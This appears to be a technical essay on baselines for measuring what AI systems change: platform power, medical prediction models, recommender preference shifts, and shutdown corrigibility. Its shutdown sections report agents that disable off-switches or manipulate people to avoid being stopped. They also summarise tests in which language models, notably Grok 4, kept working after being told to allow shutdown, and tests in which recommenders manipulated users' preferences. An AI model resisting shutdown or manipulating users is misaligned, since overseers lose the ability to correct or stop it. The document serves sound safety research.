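Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, chose the present. They wanted a measure of a digital platform's power that regulators could use without first defining its market, which is difficult when the same service deals with viewers, video makers and advertisers. Their measure is the largest average change the firm could cause by altering its algorithm:

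P = max (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], taken over all actions f in F

The sum runs over the set U of participants. For a participant u, z(u) is their data now, such as the hours they spend watching a certain kind of video, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. F is the set of actions open to the firm, and dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are. Investigators don't have to test every action, because the effect of any single one gives a lower bound on P.

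The measure, P, also bounds how much a firm can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues show that if P is small, a firm that wants accurate predictions can do little better than fit its model to the data it already has.

The firm's system is already running in z(u), so P measures what the firm could still change and leaves out what it has already changed. In the bank example, a newspaper that publishes a forecast of 0.5 produces a 0.5 chance of a run. By changing its forecast, it could move that chance to anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so its power is 0.4. Publishing 0.5 instead of nothing changes the chance by 0.3, but P doesn't capture this effect. Adding "publish nothing" to F wouldn't help, because P is the largest possible change, which would still be 0.4.

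Power and past effect can also differ greatly in size. If the newspaper publishes 0, its power is 0.8, but its forecast has lowered the chance of a run by only 0.1. Conversely, if a video service has raised people's viewing by two hours a day, and the habit is now so strong that no new ranking would alter it, the service's power over viewing time is zero. Because dist ignores the direction of a change, P is the same whether the firm could help people or hurt them.

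### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and shown its own service's products in prominent boxes. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used performative power to estimate how much traffic such changes can redirect.

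The researchers built a browser extension that can change the search results page before the user sees it. For each search, the extension randomly either left the page alone or made one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the ads and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

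Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it swapped places with the second result. The extension could hide or reorder content but not add any, so to measure the effect of *adding* boxes, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the page with the boxes hidden as the baseline:

| Change | Baseline | Share of its clicks the top result loses |
|---|---|---|
| Top result moves down one place | Google's usual page | 44% |
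| Top result moves down two places | Google's usual page | More than half |
| Shopping boxes appear | Boxes hidden | 23% |
| Boxes appear and the result moves down one place | Boxes hidden | 53% |
| Boxes and ads appear and the result moves down one place | Boxes and ads hidden | 66% |

The last three rows cover only searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, which were 3.2% of the total.

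Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how an investigator might use these figures with a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of those while it ranks first or second. They take 66% as the loss at the top position, reduce it by a fifth to allow for the second position, and conclude that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. But the 66% includes the effect of ads, and the Commission's complaint was about the boxes. The 53% figure for boxes alone gives about 24%.

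The status quo is a reasonable baseline here, because the dispute was over what Google could do to a rival by rearranging the page. Random assignment makes the evidence for an effect strong, although the researchers recruited the volunteers personally. The size of a lasting effect is less certain. The researchers assume that changing one search doesn't affect how people behave in the next, so the experiment measures the effect of occasional changes that users don't notice. If Google demoted good results permanently, people might learn to scroll further or trust the first result less.

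Clicks can't show which order is best, either. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so every ordering was nearly performatively stable, meaning that the data it produced seemed to confirm it. Google's usual top result did get more clicks in first place than other results got there, which is some evidence for Google's own order.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

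A hospital that monitors only the accuracy of its prediction model can miss harm the model causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on its records to predict who will be alive in six months.

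Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them poor forecasts and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the numbers alive after six months are:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | Total alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
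| Patients with good forecasts | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Nobody | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Twenty people die who would have lived under the old policy, and the patients who still get radiotherapy gain nothing from it. Yet the model now appears to work better when judged by its AUC, a measure hospitals often use. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the survival gap between patients denied radiotherapy and those who still get it.

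A calibration check tests whether 40% of patients with a 40% survival forecast actually survive. It would at first show a problem here, since only 20% do. But it wouldn't show whether the model was doing harm, because a model that led doctors to save those patients would also make its own forecasts wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no treatment decision that affects survival.

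The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The new model would forecast 60% and 20%, and both forecasts would be correct because the hospital would treat the same patients as before. The model would be well calibrated and have a higher AUC than the original, but the avoidable deaths would continue. Comparing the retrained model with current practice wouldn't reveal these deaths, because they already occur under current practice.

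Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if a group of patients does worse with it than under the previous treatment policy. As with other definitions that measure harm against a default, whether the model counts as harmful depends on the default chosen. Compared with treating nobody, the model in the example leads to no more deaths, since 80 patients survive either way.

The earlier policy also determines what a change in AUC means. For a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, the possibilities are:

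| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with good forecasts | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with good forecasts | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

So a fall in AUC can be a reason to keep a model, and a hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would withdraw some that were saving lives. Real hospitals are rarely this simple, because their earlier treatment decisions usually varied between patients.

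### Treated and untreated patients

The hospital's mistake was to decide whom to treat using only patients' chances of survival with treatment. Everyone in its records had received radiotherapy, so the model learned only those chances, which are 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. Doctors also need the chances without treatment, which are 60% and 20%. Treatment therefore doesn't change the chance of survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it by 20 percentage points for those with fast-growing tumours, who have the worse forecast.

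Once the model is in use, all the patients with fast-growing tumours in the hospital's new records are untreated, and all those with slow-growing tumours are treated. The hospital could still combine these records with its old ones if nothing else about its patients or care had changed.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study a general form of this problem. They want to know the expected outcome for a person with features x if that person receives the prediction ŷ:

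E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

If the model always gives people with the same features the same prediction, its data generally can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. They identify three situations in which the data can:

- The predictions contain some randomness.
- The model is more complex than the direct relationship between people's features and their outcomes.
- The predictions come in a few discrete levels, so that nearly identical people on either side of a cutoff receive different ones.

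All three require records of both the predictions and the outcomes. Even then, they only compare one prediction with another, so estimating the effect of having the model at all requires data from people for whom nobody used it.

To measure how a deployed model affects patients' survival, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some doctors, chosen at random, get the model and others don't. The difference in survival between the two groups' patients is then the effect of access to the model. A before-and-after comparison is easier but would also include the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. Hospitals and manufacturers seldom make either comparison. Boeken and colleagues cite a review of medical AI devices that the US regulator approved between 2015 and 2020, which found hardly any evaluations after deployment.

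### How preferences would have shifted

A recommender system, which selects posts or videos for a user, can change what the user wants. A system that learns to maximise long-term engagement can raise it by shifting people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalising such shifts, and presents the comparison it uses to measure them as a version of the baselines used to limit side effects.

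Carroll and colleagues consider two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, u₀. This is a starting-state baseline, so a system that followed it alone would try to stop people's tastes from ever changing. The second is how the user's preferences would have shifted naturally, which ideally means how they would develop if the user could see and consider everything available. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one who receives random recommendations.

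Let xₜ be the item the user picks at step t, uₜ their actual preferences, and u′ₜ the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. Items and preferences are both lists of numbers, and the product xₜ·uₜ measures how much the user values the item. The system maximises the expected total of

xₜ·uₜ + ν₁(xₜ·u₀) + ν₂(xₜ·u′ₜ)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each baseline. As an invented example, suppose a user has drifted towards conspiracy videos and values one at 9, but would have valued it at 3 at the start and at 2 after random recommendations. With both weights at 1, it scores 14. A cooking video with values of 6, 6 and 5 scores 17, so the system prefers to recommend that. A system that counted only current engagement would choose the conspiracy video.

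Since u′ₜ never happens, the system has to estimate it:

1. The designers collect past records of what users saw and what they chose.
2. They train a neural network to infer each user's preferences from these records, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
3. The network simulates what the user would choose from a random list, updates the estimated preferences, and repeats.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The table gives the average total over an episode for each of the three terms, first for systems trained directly on those users:

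| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Maximises all three terms over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The sum improved partly because the last system was trained to maximise it. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the long-term system, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "slightly lower engagement" suggests. The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation, so it can't measure how often real recommenders manipulate people.

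The method still worked when the systems trained on the network's simulated users instead of the true ones. The penalised system then reached a sum of 15.52. The network ranked the two systems correctly, but it overestimated the score of the unpenalised, manipulative one, giving it 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

### The search for a neutral feed

Carroll and colleagues describe random recommendations as an approximation to having no recommender at all, but the two could lead to very different behaviour. Their simulated users pick something from every list. Real people who found a random feed boring might close the app and watch television, and their tastes would then develop in response to television. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows, is another common candidate. Each baseline still contains some of the algorithm's influence:

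| Baseline | What the user does | What may remain of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | Spends the time elsewhere | Habits and opinions formed earlier, and posts that friends pass on |
| Random feed | Chooses among posts that nobody selected | Posts whose authors wrote them to suit the algorithm |
| Chronological feed | Reads new posts from followed accounts | Accounts the algorithm suggested, and posts reshared by people who still use it |
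| Current feed | Carries on as before | All of it |

Hardt and colleagues give the example of video makers who adjust the length, type and description of their videos to rank higher. A random feed of those videos would still reflect the ranking. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) raises a similar objection to chronological feeds, which still carry posts that other people saw because of the algorithm and then reshared.

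A field experiment on X suggests this matters in practice. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people use X more and made their political opinions more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

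If the algorithm's influence ended when people stopped using it, the two switches should have had roughly opposite effects. They didn't, probably because the algorithm changed whom people followed. According to a summary by Nature Asia, users who got the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts. Their chronological feed would then still have shown posts from accounts they had found through the algorithm. But the experiment didn't randomise which feed people had used beforehand, so some of the asymmetry could come from differences between the people who had chosen each feed.

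This result also changes how to read earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation. Those experiments show that temporarily removing an algorithm may do little for people who have used it for years, but they don't rule out that the algorithm affected those people earlier. Carroll and colleagues' method would have the same problem on an existing platform, because its simulation of "natural" preferences would start from users as they are today, after years of recommendations.

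Other experiments use the current feed as the baseline instead of looking for a neutral one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users, with a control group whose feeds stayed unaltered. This is the right comparison for a platform deciding whether to adopt a new ranking, but it can't measure the effects the existing ranking has already had.

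All these experiments also change the feeds of individual users while the feeds of most people around them stay the same. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a simulation to estimate what would happen if everyone's feed changed. They fitted a model to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, with separate parameters for what people see and how they respond. In every month studied, giving all simulated users a chronological feed spread their attention across more accounts and made audiences less segregated. Engagement fell modestly.

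An experiment on individuals could miss this kind of change, which concerns how audiences overlap rather than what any one person believes. But the platform's algorithm still influences the simulation. Pisani and colleagues take politicians' and outlets' posting activity as given, although a different feed might have changed it. And the simulated users can retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, when the algorithm was choosing what they saw.

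## Shutdown and the value of being off

Researchers who study feeds and hospital models compare what happens with and without a system. An agent that plans ahead makes a similar comparison itself whenever someone might switch it off, and the result determines whether it has a reason to stop them. Proposals for agents that accept shutdown rely on two comparisons. One is with the no-press world, an imagined world where nobody presses the shutdown button. The other is with the off state, and depends on what the agent's objective is worth while the agent is off.

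The off state is harder to define than it sounds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asks what an agent should do if the shutdown signal arrives while it is constructing a building. Abandoning control of the heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if the agent first takes down everything it has built, parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days.

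### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues model an agent that takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that shows whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a final action a₂. The programmers have two utility functions, which assign a number to each course of events. U_N describes the agent's normal work, and U_S rewards shutting down.

The obvious design uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, but it works only if the agent expects the same utility in both cases. If shutdown is worth too little, the agent will give up some utility to keep people from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth too much, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers.

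Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how exact the balance has to be. A simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Petrol cars earn it 2 points each and electric cars 1, until people press a button to end petrol production, after which each petrol car costs it 2 points. Left alone, people press the button after step 6. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied what an electric car earns after the press:

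| Points per electric car after the press | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Lobbies to delay the press |
| 2.0 | Doesn't lobby |
| 2.5 | Lobbies to hasten the press |

Designers would have to build the figure of 2.0 into the agent before starting it. If they waited until the button was pressed to choose the figure, the agent could try to influence that choice instead.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent calculate the balance itself. Armstrong imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An AI that doesn't care whether the explosives go off has no reason to seize the detonator. In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent's utility is

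U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does

with the compensation term

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Suppose the agent expects 10 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down. Then f is 7, and the agent expects 10 either way. The formula sets the value of the off state equal to the value of the no-press world, so the off state no longer has a value of its own. Before the press, the agent therefore behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody will ever press the button.

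Such an agent has no reason to keep its shutdown system working. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines (the figures are invented). Software that ignores the shutdown signal is worth 10.01 if nobody presses the button and −1,000 if somebody does. Software that obeys the signal takes slightly longer to write, so it is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does. After a press, f adds 1,010.01 to the value of the disobedient software and 10 to the value of the obedient software. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent gets 10.01 from the disobedient software and 10 from the obedient software, so it writes the disobedient software to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain and however large the loss.

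They thought this fault would be hard to fix because it comes from the compensation itself. Holtman later built a safety layer and proved that it avoids the fault in a large class of model worlds. The proof excludes worlds with forces strong enough to break the agent's safety features. Holtman also notes that an agent can meet all of Soares and colleagues' formal requirements and still accept correction less readily than people would want.

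### A coin and a mechanical arm

The compensation term refers to the world where nobody presses the button, so its value depends on how the agent models that world. The agent can *condition* on nobody pressing the button, or it can *intervene* by supposing that something holds the button up. The same choice arises for the AI whose starting signal might be blocked by a power failure.

In an example from Soares and colleagues, U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch, or it can first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The table extends their example to intervention, and assumes that U_S is the same whichever way the coin lands.

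| How the agent evaluates the no-press world | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on no press | 5 | 10 |
| Intervenes, but only in the compensation term | 5 | 7.5 |
| Intervenes throughout the objective | 5 | 5 |

An agent that conditions on the button not being pressed builds the arm. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the no-press world is always worth 10, and the compensation gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent behaves as if committing to press the button after bad luck prevented the bad luck. If it can't reach the button itself, it might commit to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press the button for it.

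Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix this, and leave the details to future work. The second row shows that changing the compensation term alone isn't enough. If something holds the button up, the coin is still fair, so f is 5. The agent gets 10 after heads and 5 after tails, which is still better than watching. Setting f to what this particular toss would have yielded, 0 after tails, would remove the remaining gain. Armstrong's original formula does compare worlds with the same history up to the press. But once the coin has landed tails, the arm is certain to press the button, so the matching no-press world has probability zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong therefore recommended triggering the shutdown with something like a quantum measurement, whose result nobody can know in advance.

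The post *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* describes a design that fits the last row. A rare random event either jams the button or presses it, and the agent's objective counts only these cases. Pushing the button makes no difference in any of them, so the agent has no reason to push or protect it. This design should also keep the construction machines obedient, because U_S now counts directly and nothing compensates the agent for a bad shutdown. But the post gives two reasons why the design fails.

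The agent makes bad bets because, in the cases it cares about, the button's position is unrelated to what people want. Suppose people try to press the button half the time, and the random event is equally likely to jam it or press it. In a quarter of the cases the agent cares about, the button goes down although nobody tried to press it. This almost never happens in reality, but if money is equally useful to the agent in every case, it would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when it does.

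The agent also has a reason to manipulate people. Someone who pushes a jammed button and sees the AI carry on will try to stop it by other means. The agent plans for worlds where the button is jammed, so it gains by making sure in advance that people won't try. The never-activated baseline had a similar weakness, because the engineers in the imagined world noticed the failure and reacted to it.

A commenter on *Stop button: towards a causal solution*, another proposal based on intervention, doubted that such an agent would let people use the button. The commenter imagined an AI that locks every door leading to its button. The AI's objective covers only cases in which an outside intervention made people want to press the button, so it doesn't apply when they want to press it for ordinary reasons.

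A default policy can also define the no-press world. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at a concert. It later earns points by selling drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. To prevent this, the designers make the reward for a drink depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked ID. The robot can't influence that, so it stops giving wristbands to teenagers. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this method doesn't suit an off switch, because people need the switch to control the agent in the actual world, not in the one the default policy would have produced.

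### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the agent a reason to want the switch to work. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which gives the human a utility of U_a.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.
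- It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0.

If π(U_a) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U_a) · U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U_a is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either better or worse than being off. In that case the robot does better by waiting, because it learns from the human's choice whether the action is at least as good as being off.

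Suppose an action is worth +2 or −1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.5. If it waits, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one by switching the robot off, which is worth 0. The average is then (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so waiting gains 0.5. But the result changes if the off state is worth −2, as it might be for an AI steering a car on a highway.

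| Off state | When the human presses the switch | Waiting | Acting at once | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | If the action is worth −1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Worth −2, and the human knows it | Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worth −2, but the human thinks it is 0 | If the action is worth −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the utility of the off state to 0 "without loss of generality", which is valid because they can measure every other utility relative to it. On that scale, the actions in the second row are worth +4 and +1. Both are better than being off, so the robot gains nothing from a switch that the human will never use. Setting the off state to 0 does not determine whether the robot could do anything worse than stopping. In the third row, the human and the robot disagree about the off state, and the robot serves the human better by disabling the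 switch.

They model human error differently, with a human who knows the values but sometimes chooses wrongly, most often when little is at stake:

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

The human makes more mistakes as β increases. If being off is worth 0 and β = 1, the human allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time, so waiting is worth about 0.75. With β = 4, the human allows them 62% and 44% of the time, and waiting is worth only 0.40, less than acting at once. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

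A robot that is certain of the human's utility waits for the human's decision only if the human is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain. Designers can't simply add uncertainty, though, because a robot that knows less about what people want also chooses worse actions. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's utility only from the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

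In reinforcement learning, the value of the off state often comes from a programming convention. If shutdown ends all rewards, its value is 0, and the agent's behaviour depends on whether its other rewards are positive or negative. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that gets a reward of 0 in the shutdown state and negative rewards everywhere else, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can. With γ = 0.99, running forever is worth −100 to an agent that loses a point at every step, and +100 to one that gains a point. Adding 2 to every reward would turn the first agent into the second. In a task that never ends, the same change would not affect the agent's behaviour.

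### When doing nothing leads to shutdown

Side-effect penalties have to account for the value of the off state when the no-op leads to shutdown. Turner and colleagues designed a gridworld called Correction, in which the agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. It can't reach its goal in time without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the task unfinished.

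The attainable utility penalty here compares the agent with a baseline in which it is off and can't pursue any auxiliary goal. Relative to that baseline, disabling the switch only increases the agent's abilities, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero.

| Agent | What it does with the off-switch |
|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise baseline, rollouts, gains and losses) | Leaves it alone |
| Inaction AUP (initial inaction baseline) | Leaves it alone |
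| Decrease AUP (only losses) | Disables it |
| Relative reachability (only losses) | Disables it |
| Starting state AUP | Disables it |
| Model-free AUP (no rollouts) | Disables it |
| Standard (no penalty) | Disables it |

The model-free agent counts gains but compares only one step at a time. Suppose its single auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on, with γ = 0.996. If it disables the switch now, that goal is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it takes a no-op now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the goal is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 249. The penalty is then based on a difference of 1. If the comparison were instead with a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing, the rollout would end in shutdown, where the goal is worth 0, and the difference would be 250.

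A heavier penalty doesn't solve this. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1, and at that weight, agents in the other gridworlds never reached the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which every auxiliary goal is worth 0, so the penalty applies to finishing the task as it does to being switched off.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the same world and confirmed the effect of counting only losses. With the initial inaction baseline, agents using the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents using the versions that counted changes in both directions didn't. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they found that all agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone. They think this is probably because disabling it is irreversible.

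They also report that the pattern disappears in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. So these results depend on how the programmer represents the off state. Counting gains also has a drawback, because it penalises useful improvements as well as resistance to shutdown.

### Leaving the off state without a price

Utility indifference and the off-switch game both assign a value to being off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that any such value is likely to cause trouble. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem and criticises it. The theorem concerns an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone, or press it. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and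 reliably presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. A human's request is also evidence that carrying on would be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had tampered with the button after being told to stop, but one of the theorem's six assumptions rules out caring about this. The objection works only if training has produced an agent that cares about such wishes. Thornley doubts that training can make an agent always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent could fall well short of that and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

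Thornley's own solution is an agent that prefers one course of events to another only if both have the same length. Thornley calls this condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. If the agent will run for two steps, it prefers two coins to one, and likewise if it will run for five. But it has no preference between any two-step run and any five-step run.

Lacking a preference between lives of different lengths differs from being exactly indifferent between them. If an agent were indifferent between getting one coin in a two-step life and one coin in a five-step life, adding a second coin to the longer life would make the agent prefer it and give the agent a reason to avoid early shutdown. Under POST, the second coin makes the longer life better than five-step lives with fewer coins, but still neither better nor worse than the two-step life. Designers therefore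 don't have to assign a value to being off or keep updating compensation for shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related separation in a game where a human sends an AI instructions. In that game, preferences about whether the AI shuts down and preferences about what else it does must not depend on each other.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards POST in gridworlds where the agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Thorstad describes the two scores they used. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

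Neutrality = −Σ P(L = l) · log₂ P(L = l), summed over the possible lengths l

With two possible game lengths, this score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects in a game of a given length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

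Thorstad argues that these scores don't reflect the coins an agent loses by being neutral. In one layout, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. A standard agent often learns to press it and collect both coins, while a neutral agent does so only half the time. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100. An agent that always extends the game collects 100, and a neutral agent averages 50.5, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

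How much this matters probably depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If its operators decide, a neutral agent loses nothing, because it collects as much as possible in whatever time it gets. It does lose something when staying on is part of its job. The AI at the water plant may have to arrange its own backup power before a storm, and a town wouldn't want it to do so only half the time. But the training is meant to remove the disposition to keep itself running.

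### Unclear instructions in shutdown tests

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether tests had shown language models resisting shutdown or only confused about what they were supposed to do. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer more problems. Thorstad called this the most comprehensive assessment as of June 2026, and the figures below come from Thorstad's account.

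| What the instructions added | Share of runs with resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the warning | 88–95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| Comply with shutdown requests | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Comply even if shutdown interferes with the task | Grok 4 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over literally any other instruction | Grok 4 2% |

In the first row, the models had a task to finish and a warning that a shutdown would interrupt it, but no instruction about which took priority. The default could have been to solve all the problems or to let the shutdown happen, so Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising. One added instruction brought the rates for o3 and GPT-5 close to zero. Grok 4's 67% is harder to attribute to unclear priorities, because the instructions then addressed the conflict between the shutdown and the task.

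Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined whether the models might also have been confused about how to comply. When they told three leading models that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace the models. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when told this, so the result counts against self-preservation as the explanation.

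Thorstad adds that the evidence comes from a single task in which continuing to work harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models. On these figures, unclear instructions seem to explain most of the resistance. But the clarified tests measure whether models obey a precise order to stop, and operators won't always write one. For a model that gets a long task and a vague notice of shutdown, the rates in the first row may better predict how often it will resist.

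## What the control group may use in uplift trials

In an uplift trial, the AI stays on, and researchers randomly choose who gets access to it. They use the control group's results to estimate what the other group would have achieved without the AI.

If the two arms are large enough, they differ on average only in access. The average outcome in the AI arm then estimates E[Y(1)], and the average in the control arm estimates E[Y(0)]. Uplift is either the difference between the two averages or their ratio:

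U = E[Y(1)] / E[Y(0)]

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that trials of harmful tasks use the ratio of the success rate with AI to the control group's success rate. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. If some people with AI succeed but no controls do, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible.

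Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the researchers determine what Y(0) means when they decide what the controls may use.

### From no tools to an earlier model

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, and found that control arms varied widely. Some researchers allowed the control group only basic internet search or other tools without AI, while others gave it access to human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so the effect of an assistant is always relative to some earlier technology.

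| What the controls may use | What the comparison measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | What the AI adds to people's own knowledge | Almost nobody would really attempt the task without a search engine |
| Today's internet | What the AI adds to everything already available, including AI search summaries | The internet changes from one trial to the next |
| The internet without AI features | What AI tools add altogether | Researchers have to keep people away from AI, possibly for weeks |
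| An earlier year's resources | What AI has added since that year | Somebody has to reconstruct that year's internet |
| An earlier model | What the newer model adds | The comparison leaves out whatever the earlier model had already added |

Some safety thresholds specify the year to use for the fourth option. Vaccaro and colleagues reject the first option because withholding ordinary tools makes unassisted people look less capable than they are.

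Suppose that 60% of the people in an AI arm complete a task (the figures are invented). The measured uplift depends on the control arm:

| Control arm | Controls who succeed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI features | 25% | 2.4 | 35 points |
| Today's internet | 40% | 1.5 | 20 points |
| An earlier model | 55% | 1.1 | 5 points |

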